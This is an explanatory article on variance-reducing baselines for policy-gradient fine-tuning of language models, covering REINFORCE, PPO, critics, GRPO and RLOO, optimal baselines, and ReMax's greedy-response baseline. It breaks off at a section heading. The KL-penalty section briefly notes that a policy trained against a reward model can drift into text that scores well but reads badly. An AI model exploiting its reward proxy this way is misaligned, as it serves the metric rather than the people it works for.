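# Greedy-decoding and other critic-free baselines for policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models

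## How reinforcement learning tunes a language model, and what the critic does

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a language model. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The methods in common use are policy-gradient methods, which use a handful of sampled responses to estimate the direction in which the weights should move. These estimates are noisy. To reduce the noise, these methods usually subtract a baseline, which is a guess at the model's expected score, from each response's score. The update then depends on how far the response scored above or below the baseline.

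Methods differ in how they estimate the expected score and how much computation the estimate takes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), made famous by early chat models, uses a second neural network, the critic, which is commonly as large as the language model. Other methods reduce computation by omitting the critic. ReMax uses the score of the model's greedy response, produced by always taking the most probable next token. An older method uses a running average of past scores. REINFORCE++ centres and scales scores over a whole training batch. What these methods lose by omitting the critic depends on what it contributes to a training step.

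### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. In each training step, the policy samples a response to every prompt in a batch, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each finished response receives a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The optimiser then changes $\theta$, and the next step starts from the new policy.

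The reward can come from a reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgements. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). When answers are clearly right or wrong, a program can score them instead. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training works much the same way in both cases.

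The literature describes the reinforcement learning step in two ways. In the first, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward is zero until the last token. In the second, the whole response is a single action that ends the episode. The InstructGPT paper uses the second description, calling its set-up a "bandit environment", but trains with PPO, which works token by token.

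### The REINFORCE gradient and its noise

Take a single prompt $x$. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where the sum runs over every possible response. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. Nor is it yet an average that sampling could estimate. The log-derivative step makes it one. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

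$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses. We estimate it by sampling a response, computing the score vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and multiplying that vector by the reward. The score vector points in the direction that makes the sampled response more probable. It is a sum of one term per token, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. The reward is only a multiplier, so it need not be differentiable and can come from a pass-or-fail test or a neural network.

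This estimator is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Baselines were part of the method from the start. Its name abbreviates the formula for the update, and Lambert points out that one factor in that formula, the "offset reinforcement", is the reward minus a baseline.

On average the estimate is right. Any single estimate can be far off, and a toy case shows how far. Suppose a policy has only two responses, A and B, which it picks with equal probability, and one weight that sets the log-odds of B. A earns a reward of 10 and B earns 11. The score is +0.5 when the policy samples B and −0.5 when it samples A, so a one-sample estimate comes out as either 5.5 or −5. The mean of the two is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but neither sample is anywhere near it and half of all samples point the wrong way. Now subtract 10.5 from both rewards. Both samples give exactly 0.25. (Subtracting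 a number chosen without regard to the sampled response leaves the mean alone, for reasons that belong with the theory of baselines.)

Real responses add a further difficulty because one number multiplies the gradient terms of hundreds or thousands of tokens. If a proof is sound until a slip in its last line, and its reward falls below the baseline, the update makes every step less probable, including the sound ones. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) explains that variance grows with the length of the episode because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of past and future actions.

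The noise can prevent the model from learning. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model, using REINFORCE without a baseline, and the reward did not improve. They attributed this to the variance of the gradients and decided against using this method on larger models.

### PPO: the clipped ratio

PPO changes REINFORCE by reusing each batch of responses for several updates and by using the critic to weight each token separately.

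Reuse creates a mismatch. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token,

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before $y_t$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that did the sampling. Unchecked, the ratio can drive the policy a long way on the strength of a few old samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore maximise the average over tokens of

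$$\begin{cases}\hat A_t\,\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A_t\ge 0,\\ \hat A_t\,\max(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A_t<0,\end{cases}$$

in which $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the token: how much better things went than the baseline predicted. If the advantage is positive and the token is already more than $1+\epsilon$ times as probable as before, the expression is flat and that token contributes no gradient. The same happens for a negative advantage once the ratio has dropped below $1-\epsilon$. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty the average was −0.39.

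Clipping seems to matter much less for language models. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that it was active less than 5% of the time on average and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. Lambert notes that many runs take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never occurs, though a method called DAPO takes 16 steps per batch. When the ratio is 1, the gradient of PPO's objective is $\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, which is the REINFORCE form with a separate weight for each token, so the critic is the main difference between PPO and REINFORCE.

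### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The critic is a network $V(s_t)$ that takes a prompt and a partial response and predicts the reward still to come. It learns alongside the policy by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the sampled responses. The InstructGPT team initialised its critic with the reward model's weights.

There is more than one way to turn these predictions into an advantage. PPO implementations usually rely on generalised advantage estimation, from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the surprise at each token, the amount by which the outlook changed when the policy wrote it:

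$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

with $r_t$ the reward attached to that token. The advantage is then a weighted sum of the present surprise and all later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The two parameters look interchangeable in the formula but do different things. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that arrive late, and any value below 1 biases the gradient however good the critic is. Practice with language models sets $\gamma=1$, since what matters is the finished response. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how far the estimate leans on the critic. At $\lambda=0$ only the immediate surprise counts. This has low variance, but it is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda=1$ the sum telescopes: each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. With $\gamma=1$ and a reward only at the end, what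 remains is

$$\hat A_t=r(x,y)-V(s_t).$$

Here the critic is only a baseline that varies with position in the response, so its errors can add noise to the gradient estimate but cannot bias it.

Lambert illustrates the critic with a six-token response that ends with a reward of 0.73. The predictions come from that illustration, and the advantages follow from the formula with $\gamma=1$ and no other rewards.

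| Token | Critic's prediction | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At $\lambda=0$ the first token gets credit only for raising the prediction from 0.45 to 0.55. At $\lambda=1$ it gets credit for the whole difference between 0.45 and the final reward, including the effect of later tokens.

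Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradients are less noisy than in robotics or games, and reducing variance further is not worth the added bias. The result is evidence against using the critic's forecasts in place of the actual reward, but not quite against critics altogether, because the best run still subtracted a learned $V(s_t)$.

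### The KL penalty

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, and a policy that trains against one without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The standard restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward becomes

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

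The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is the average of the logarithm, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that tuning $\beta$ mattered for performance. The logarithm splits into one term per token, and PPO applies each token's share of the penalty to that token's reward, so rewards can be nonzero before the final token. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common since the field turned to automatically checkable rewards, and that many reasoning projects switch it off.

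### Four models in memory

With a reward model and a KL penalty in place, PPO has four networks to hold:

- The policy, which samples the responses and which the optimiser updates.
- The critic, which predicts the reward to come at every token and which the optimiser also updates.
- The reference model, frozen, which supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
- The reward model, also frozen, which scores finished responses.

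The two trained networks use most of the memory, because training also requires storing gradients, activations and optimiser state. Li and colleagues attribute roughly half of PPO's GPU memory to the critic. A run with an automatic checker and no KL penalty needs neither of the frozen models, so the critic is the only large network besides the policy. The critic also has to learn while the policy it is predicting keeps changing, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled how best to train a value function from a language model.

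### Why a critic looks dispensable for text

Li and colleagues argue that PPO uses a critic to address problems that text generation mostly doesn't have. In general reinforcement learning, they say, a critic makes better use of data when the environment is random, and it saves computation by predicting outcomes that would be slow to simulate in full. They contrast this with three features of language tasks.

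Responses are quick to sample, whereas a robot or a game of Go may need a long and expensive run before the result is known. In 2023, a language model with fewer than 10 billion parameters could usually produce a response and have its reward within three seconds, so there was little reason to predict a reward that could be observed so quickly. This feature is now the most outdated, since reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

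The current prefix and the token appended to it fully determine the next state, and the reward model always gives the same text the same score. A critic therefore has no randomness in the environment to average out. The policy's sampling is still random, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so two continuations of the same prefix can receive very different rewards.

The reward comes only at the end, so Li and colleagues conclude that the task is close to a single decision, for which a network that estimates the value of intermediate states may be of little use. I find this the most contestable of the three, because Schulman and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact in their 2015 paper. They argued that value functions address the difficulty of a long delay between an action and its reward.

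### Group baselines

Two other critic-free methods, which serve as points of comparison for the rest, sample $G$ responses to the same prompt and judge each against its siblings. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average $\bar r$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

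$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

In both GRPO and RLOO, all tokens in a response get the same weight. Without the division by $\sigma$, GRPO's weight is $(G-1)/G$ times RLOO's, though GRPO also keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

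## What makes a baseline valid, and what makes it good

In the toy example with rewards of 10 and 11, subtracting 10.5 removed all the noise without changing the average gradient. Subtracting almost any number leaves the average unchanged, but reducing the noise is harder. The usual choice, the expected reward, normally reduces it, though in some cases it makes the estimate noisier than it would be with no baseline.

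### Why the average gradient does not change

Fix a prompt $x$. Write $r$ for the reward of a sampled response $y$, $b$ for the baseline and $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the score vector. (This $s$ is unrelated to the state $s_t$ in the token-by-token notation.) The gradient estimate is $(r-b)\,s$, so the baseline contributes $-b\,s$. For a fixed number $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,s]=b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

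The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the score vectors average to zero. Weaver and Tao (2013) give this proof in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2001, and credit the result to Williams. They point out that Marbach and Tsitsiklis described in 1998 a bias proportional to the gap between the baseline and the average reward, without noticing that the constant of proportionality was zero.

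The baseline can also be random. If $b$ is independent of $y$ given the prompt, the expectation splits into $\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]$, and the second factor is zero. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) states the condition in this form for language models. A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, the current weights, rewards from earlier steps, or the rewards of other responses that the policy sampled independently, but not on $y$ itself. The training code must also treat $b$ as a constant when differentiating, even if $b$ came from the current policy.

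The same argument applies to each token. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the next token's score vector averages to zero, so its baseline can depend on all of that context. A critic's $V(s_t)$ therefore causes no bias at $\lambda=1$, even though it depends on part of the response.

The proof assumes that the responses come from the same policy whose log-probabilities the code differentiates. PPO breaks this assumption by reusing old samples. The common practice of sampling with one piece of software and training with another also breaks it slightly, because the two can give different token probabilities for identical weights. Multiplying each score vector by the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies makes the average zero again. But Han and Hu show that if the ratio is clipped or truncated, the weighted score vectors no longer average to zero, and adding a constant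 to every reward changes the expected update. The effect is probably small where clipping is rare, as it was in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues.

### When a response's own reward enters its baseline

A plain group mean violates the independence condition, because it includes the reward of the response it is judging. Take $N$ independent responses with mean reward $\bar r$. For response $i$,

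$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r\,s_i]=\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i]+\frac1N\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{E}[r_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]=\frac1N\nabla_\theta J,$$

since every term in the sum is zero. Subtracting this from $\mathbb{E}[r_is_i]=\nabla_\theta J$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i\big]=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\nabla_\theta J.$$

*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves the same result for groups of agent runs. The expected gradient points in the right direction but is too short, by a quarter at $N=4$ and by about 6% at $N=16$. At $N=1$ the baseline equals the reward, so the policy learns nothing.

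The leave-one-out mean restores the expected gradient to its full length, but adjusting the learning rate can also compensate for the factor of $1-1/N$, as *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) notes. Independence is therefore sufficient for a harmless baseline but not necessary. The factor is still $1-1/N$ for all $N$ responses if each answers a different prompt.

This only works because a plain mean gives each response the same fixed share, $1/N$, of its own baseline. The standard deviation in GRPO's formula changes with the sampled rewards. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, distinguishes subtracting the group mean, which rescales the expected gradient by a constant factor, from dividing by the standard deviation, which biases the estimate.

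### The baseline with the least variance

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Sutton proposed the average reward as a baseline in 1984, on intuition. According to Weaver and Tao, Williams found no basis for preferring one baseline to another. Dayan derived the best baseline for a choice between two actions in 1990. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter derived it for a much wider class of problems.

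For a single prompt the derivation is short. Gradient variance is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient:

$$\mathcal V(b)=\mathbb{E}\big\|(r-b)s-\nabla_\theta J\big\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2.$$

The last term does not involve $b$, because every valid baseline gives the same expected gradient. Expanding the other term gives a parabola in $b$:

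$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\|s\|^2\big]-2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\|s\|^2\big]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero yields

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\,r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

The best baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared length of each response's score vector. Responses with long score vectors move the model's parameters most, so they add the most noise when their advantage is large. The baseline should therefore lie close to their rewards.

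Completing the square gives the cost of using any other number:

$$\mathcal V(b)-\mathcal V(b^*)=\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,(b-b^*)^2.$$

Using no baseline means setting $b=0$, which makes the variance $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,(b^*)^2$ higher than it is at the optimal baseline $b^*$. When $b^*$ is positive, a baseline therefore gives lower variance than no baseline only if it lies between 0 and $2b^*$.

With many prompts, each has its own $b^*$, and Greensmith and colleagues show that the overall excess variance is the average of the excess for each prompt. Sampling prompts also adds noise, which only more prompts can reduce, whatever the baseline. The true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, so a batch with unusual prompts gives an unusual gradient even if the estimate for each prompt is perfect.

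For samples from an older policy, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives a best baseline whose weights depend on both the probability ratios and the gradient lengths. It reduces to the formula above when all the ratios are 1.

### Why the usual target is the expected reward

Computing $b^*$ exactly requires the length of every response's score vector, which means a separate gradient calculation for each response. Most methods avoid this by ignoring $\|s\|^2$ and minimising the mean squared advantage. Let $\mu$ be the expected reward for the prompt. Writing $r-b$ as $(r-\mu)+(\mu-b)$ and squaring gives

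$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(r)+(b-\mu)^2,$$

because the cross term contains $\mathbb{E}[r-\mu]$, which is zero. The minimum is at $b=\mu$. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, present this as the standard simplification and say openly that it neglects the score vectors. Under it, choosing a baseline becomes a forecasting problem: predict the expected reward for this prompt under the current policy.

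Forecasts are usually noisy. If $b$ is random but independent of the response, its own variance joins the bill:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(r)+\operatorname{Var}(b)+\big(\mathbb{E}[b]-\mu\big)^2.$$

The reward of one other sampled response to the same prompt is an unbiased estimate of that prompt's mean reward. But it varies as much as the reward itself, so using it as the baseline makes the mean squared advantage twice what the true mean would give. An average over different prompts varies less but is centred on the wrong value for most of them. Zeng and colleagues combine per-prompt and cross-prompt averages to balance the two errors.

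The formula for $b^*$ also shows what the simplification costs. Since $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2r]=\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,\mu+\operatorname{Cov}(\|s\|^2,r)$,

$$b^*-\mu=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\|s\|^2,r)}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2},\qquad \mathcal V(\mu)-\mathcal V(b^*)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\|s\|^2,r)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

The expected reward is the optimal baseline exactly when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score. Greensmith and colleagues call it a good choice when the two are nearly independent, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same condition for language agents.

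Jiang and colleagues also state a lemma that the gradient variance equals $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ times the variance of $r-b$. This cannot be right in general. Subtracting a constant from $r$ does not change its variance, so the lemma implies that every fixed baseline is equally good, which contradicts their formula for the best baseline.

### Two tokens, where the mean is the wrong choice

Consider a policy that writes a single token. It picks the good token with probability $p$ and earns 1, or picks the bad token and earns 0. The probabilities come from a softmax over two adjustable numbers called logits, one for each token. The score vector with respect to the two logits is

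$$s=\begin{cases}(1-p)\,(1,-1) & \text{for the good token},\\ -p\,(1,-1) & \text{for the bad token}.\end{cases}$$

Their squared lengths are $2(1-p)^2$ and $2p^2$. When $p$ is high, sampling the good token hardly moves the logits, whereas sampling the bad token moves them a lot. Putting this into the formula gives

$$b^*=\frac{p\cdot 2(1-p)^2\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 2p^2\cdot 0}{p\cdot 2(1-p)^2+(1-p)\cdot 2p^2}=\frac{2p(1-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}=1-p.$$

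Suppose a softmax policy chooses between two actions, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and picks the first with probability $p$. The usual baseline is the expected reward, $p$, but the best baseline is the failure rate, $b=1-p$. This is a case of Dayan's result, which weights each action's reward by the *other* action's probability. The advantages are then $p$ for success and $-(1-p)$ for failure. Multiplying each by its score vector gives the true gradient, $p(1-p)(1,-1)$, so the gradient estimate has zero variance.

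The table gives the values for $p=0.9$. The estimates are for the good token's logit, whose true gradient is 0.09. The other logit's estimate is always the same number with the opposite sign, and the variance includes both logits.

| Baseline | Estimate after good token | Estimate after bad token | Gradient variance | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.0018 | 0.90 |
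| Expected reward (0.9) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| Best (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.73 |

Using the expected reward as the baseline makes the estimate 64 times noisier than using no baseline. The common, successful token gets almost no weight, so nearly all the learning comes from the one sample in ten that fails. Yet this baseline has by far the lowest mean squared advantage, so ranking the three baselines by this proxy for noise puts the worst one first.

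The mean reward gives higher variance than no baseline whenever it exceeds $2b^*$, which here means $p>2(1-p)$, or $p>2/3$. At $p=0.2$ it cuts the variance from 0.2048 to 0.1152. At $p=0.5$ it equals the best baseline, which is why 10.5 worked so well in the earlier example with two equally likely responses.

### What changes for long responses

Most responses contain many choices that have little effect on the reward, such as which synonym to use or how to open a sentence. These choices increase the norm of the score vector about equally in good and bad responses, which weakens the correlation between the norm and the reward.

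The two-token case can be extended to show how quickly this happens. Suppose the response contains the same decisive token, with $p=0.9$, plus other tokens that add a constant $C$ to the squared score length whatever the reward. Treat the logits at each position as separate weights, so that the squared lengths simply add up. Then

$$b^*=\frac{0.9\,C+0.018}{C+0.18}.$$

Each free choice between two equally likely words adds 0.5 to the squared norm of the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the logits. One such choice moves the best baseline from 0.1 to about 0.69, which makes the expected reward of 0.9 a much better baseline than none. Twenty move it to 0.886. The failure in the two-token case therefore occurs only when the decision that earns the reward is almost the only uncertain one in the response.

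Weaver and Tao proved a similar result for a task that never ends and gives a reward at every step. The best constant baseline approaches the average reward as the learner weights distant rewards more heavily. In a three-state simulation, this baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost the average at 0.99.

In real language models, unlike in the calculation above, the other tokens may not contribute equally to good and bad responses. For example, wrong answers may be longer or more hesitant than right ones. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) assume that the tokens' gradients are roughly orthogonal and have similar typical lengths. The squared score length is then proportional to the number of tokens, and the best baseline is the average reward weighted by each response's token count.

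Suppose a prompt has a success rate of one half, with correct answers running to 1,000 tokens and wrong ones to 3,000. The length-weighted baseline $b^*$ is 0.25, while the expected reward is 0.5. The expected reward equals $2b^*$, so on this assumption subtracting it would not reduce the variance.

The evidence for length as a proxy is mixed. When Hao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 68.50% with their baseline and 67.96% with GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, it was 50.00% with their baseline and 50.21% with GRPO. These gaps are small, and the comparison does not isolate the baseline because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

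Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, measured score lengths more directly. They used the squared length of a token's score vector with respect to its logits,

$$1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Ordinary output probabilities are enough to compute it. It is close to zero for a token the policy was nearly sure to write, so a long stretch of predictable text adds very little. Summed over each response, this measure varied widely among responses of equal length, and within a group the longer responses could have the smaller totals.

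They then used these totals as weights for a whole-response baseline when training Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its best score on the 2025 AIME was 30.10, against 27.29 for length weighting and 24.38 for RLOO. On the 2024 AIME, length weighting came first with 35.31, followed by 33.13 and 28.96. Both weighted baselines beat the plain leave-one-out mean, which suggests that the correlation between reward and score length matters in practice. But these are peak scores, which conceal any later collapse in training, and the proxy ignores the overlap between different tokens' gradients. (The main proposal of the 2026 paper is a separate baseline for every token.)

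The expected reward is a reasonable target for the baseline when responses are long, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal. When the score vectors (gradients of the log-probability) of failures have larger norms than those of successes, the best baseline is lower than the expected reward.

### A running example with two prompts

We can compare baselines by their mean squared advantage in a small example with two prompts, A and B, that come up equally often. The policy succeeds on A with probability 0.9 and on B with probability 0.2, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

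With no baseline, the mean squared advantage is the average squared reward. A 0-or-1 reward equals its own square, so this is $(0.9+0.2)/2=0.55$. Using each prompt's true expected reward as its baseline leaves only the variance of the reward, which is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for A and $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ for B. The average is then 0.125, about 77% lower than with no baseline. No baseline that is independent of the sampled response can go below 0.125, because the remaining variance comes from the policy's own sampling.

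These figures ignore the lengths of the score vectors, and including them can reverse the comparison. If A and B were each a choice between two tokens, the average gradient variance within a prompt would be 0.1033 with no baseline and 0.1152 with the true means. The example is a better guide to long responses, where score length and reward are usually less closely related. Even there, it weights both prompts equally, whereas in the actual gradient the prompt with longer score vectors contributes more noise.

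### Centring is different from scaling

Subtracting a baseline centres the rewards. Many methods also scale the result, dividing the advantages by a standard deviation so that their typical size is about 1. If every advantage is divided by the same constant $c$, the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of $c$ and the variance by $c^2$. The typical error shrinks exactly as much as the gradient does, so the relative noise stays the same. The optimiser takes a shorter or longer step in the same noisy direction, and a different learning rate would have the same effect. (Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of gradient size and so largely cancels a constant of this kind anyway.)

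In the running example, dividing the raw rewards by $\sqrt{0.55}\approx0.74$ or the properly centred advantages by $\sqrt{0.125}\approx0.35$ brings the mean squared advantage to 1. The scaling leaves the raw-reward estimate as noisy relative to its gradient as before, so a comparison of baselines by mean squared advantage has to use the unscaled values.

Dividing by a different number for each prompt changes how much each prompt counts. The true standard deviations are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Dividing by them multiplies A's gradient by 3.33 and B's by 2.5, so A's influence relative to B's grows by a third. The expected update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward, even when the standard deviations are known exactly. Zeng and colleagues cite work finding that this division biases the objective without improving results, and leave it out of their main experiments.

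## The greedy response as baseline: ReMax

ReMax generates one extra response to each prompt, the greedy response, and uses its reward as an estimate of the policy's expected reward. This baseline works well when the greedy response's reward is close to the average reward of sampled responses. On problems with right and wrong answers, these two values can differ widely, and the baseline then reduces the variance of the gradient estimate only slightly or even increases it.

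### Self-critical training of image captioners

The greedy baseline comes from image captioning. In 2016, a typical captioning system was a recurrent network that generated a sentence one word at a time. Researchers trained it to predict the next word in human-written captions, then graded it on CIDEr, an automatic score that compares a finished caption with several human ones. CIDEr is not differentiable, so the usual training could not optimise it directly. REINFORCE could, because it requires only a score for each caption. An earlier method, MIXER, had already combined REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

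Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced the learned baseline with the score of the caption that the current model produces with its test-time decoder. They mostly used greedy decoding, which requires one extra forward pass. Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the test-time caption.

"Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" gives two reasons for using the greedy caption's reward as the baseline. First, there is no second model to train, which avoids the instability of training two models on each other's outputs. Second, the paper argues that this baseline makes training consistent with test-time use, because comparing samples with the test-time caption forces the model to improve under the test-time decoder.

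The second argument is weaker than it looks. A valid baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so self-critical training maximises the average reward of *sampled* captions, as REINFORCE does with any valid baseline. The greedy caption affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. The results of Rennie and colleagues fit this reading. Reinforcement learning made greedy decoding nearly as good as beam search, whether they trained with the greedy baseline, a learned baseline or none. Beam search keeps several partial captions at each step and usually finds better captions than greedy decoding. For their strongest architecture, it raised CIDEr from 97.9 to 99.4 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it added only 0.3 points with the greedy baseline, 0.1 with a learned baseline and 0.3 with none.

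Over four random seeds, CIDEr averaged 110.4 with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline. The greedy baseline also generally gave lower gradient variance than the learned one, except in the first epoch, when its variance was much higher. Rennie and colleagues explain that most captions sampled at that stage scored well below the greedy caption. The baseline was therefore far above the expected reward, and nearly every sample received a large negative weight.

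A variant uses a separate baseline for each word. For the word at position $t$, the model keeps the sampled words before it and completes the caption greedily, and the score of that caption is the baseline. This baseline is still valid because it depends only on earlier words. The variant gave no significant further gain on captions.

### The algorithm step by step

Li and colleagues brought the greedy baseline to large language models in 2023 and published a revised version of their paper in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The name ReMax combines REINFORCE with argmax, the operation that picks the most probable token. For each prompt $x$ in a batch of $N$, the algorithm does the following:

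1. It samples a response $y$ from the policy.
2. It generates the greedy response $\hat y$, choosing $\hat y_t=\arg\max_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$ at every position.
3. It scores both responses and subtracts, which gives the advantage $A=r(x,y)-r(x,\hat y)$.
4. It runs the sampled response through the policy to obtain the log-probability of each token.
5. It adds up those log-probabilities, multiplies the sum by $A$, averages over the batch and flips the sign to get a loss.
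6. It takes one optimiser step to reduce the loss.

The resulting gradient estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

If the reward model gives a sampled response 3.6 and the greedy response 2.1, every token of the sampled response gets a weight of 3.6 − 2.1 = 1.5. ReMax uses the greedy response only for its reward and doesn't backpropagate through it.

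Li and colleagues count six lines of main code, against more than thirty for PPO. Removing the critic and taking one step per batch also removes four settings that users of PPO have to tune: the clipping threshold, the $\lambda$ of generalised advantage estimation, the critic's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. The reference model stays if the run uses a KL penalty. (The savings in memory and time belong with the comparison of costs.)

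There are two ways to add the KL penalty, both of which subtract a term from each token's advantage. The one-step form subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model at that token. The full-step form subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. The full-step form gives the correct gradient of the penalty on the whole response, because an early token changes which later tokens the policy can write. The one-step form ignores that influence, which makes it biased but less noisy. Both worked in training Llama-2-7B once Li and colleagues had cut $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 for the full-step form.

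### Why the greedy reward is a valid baseline

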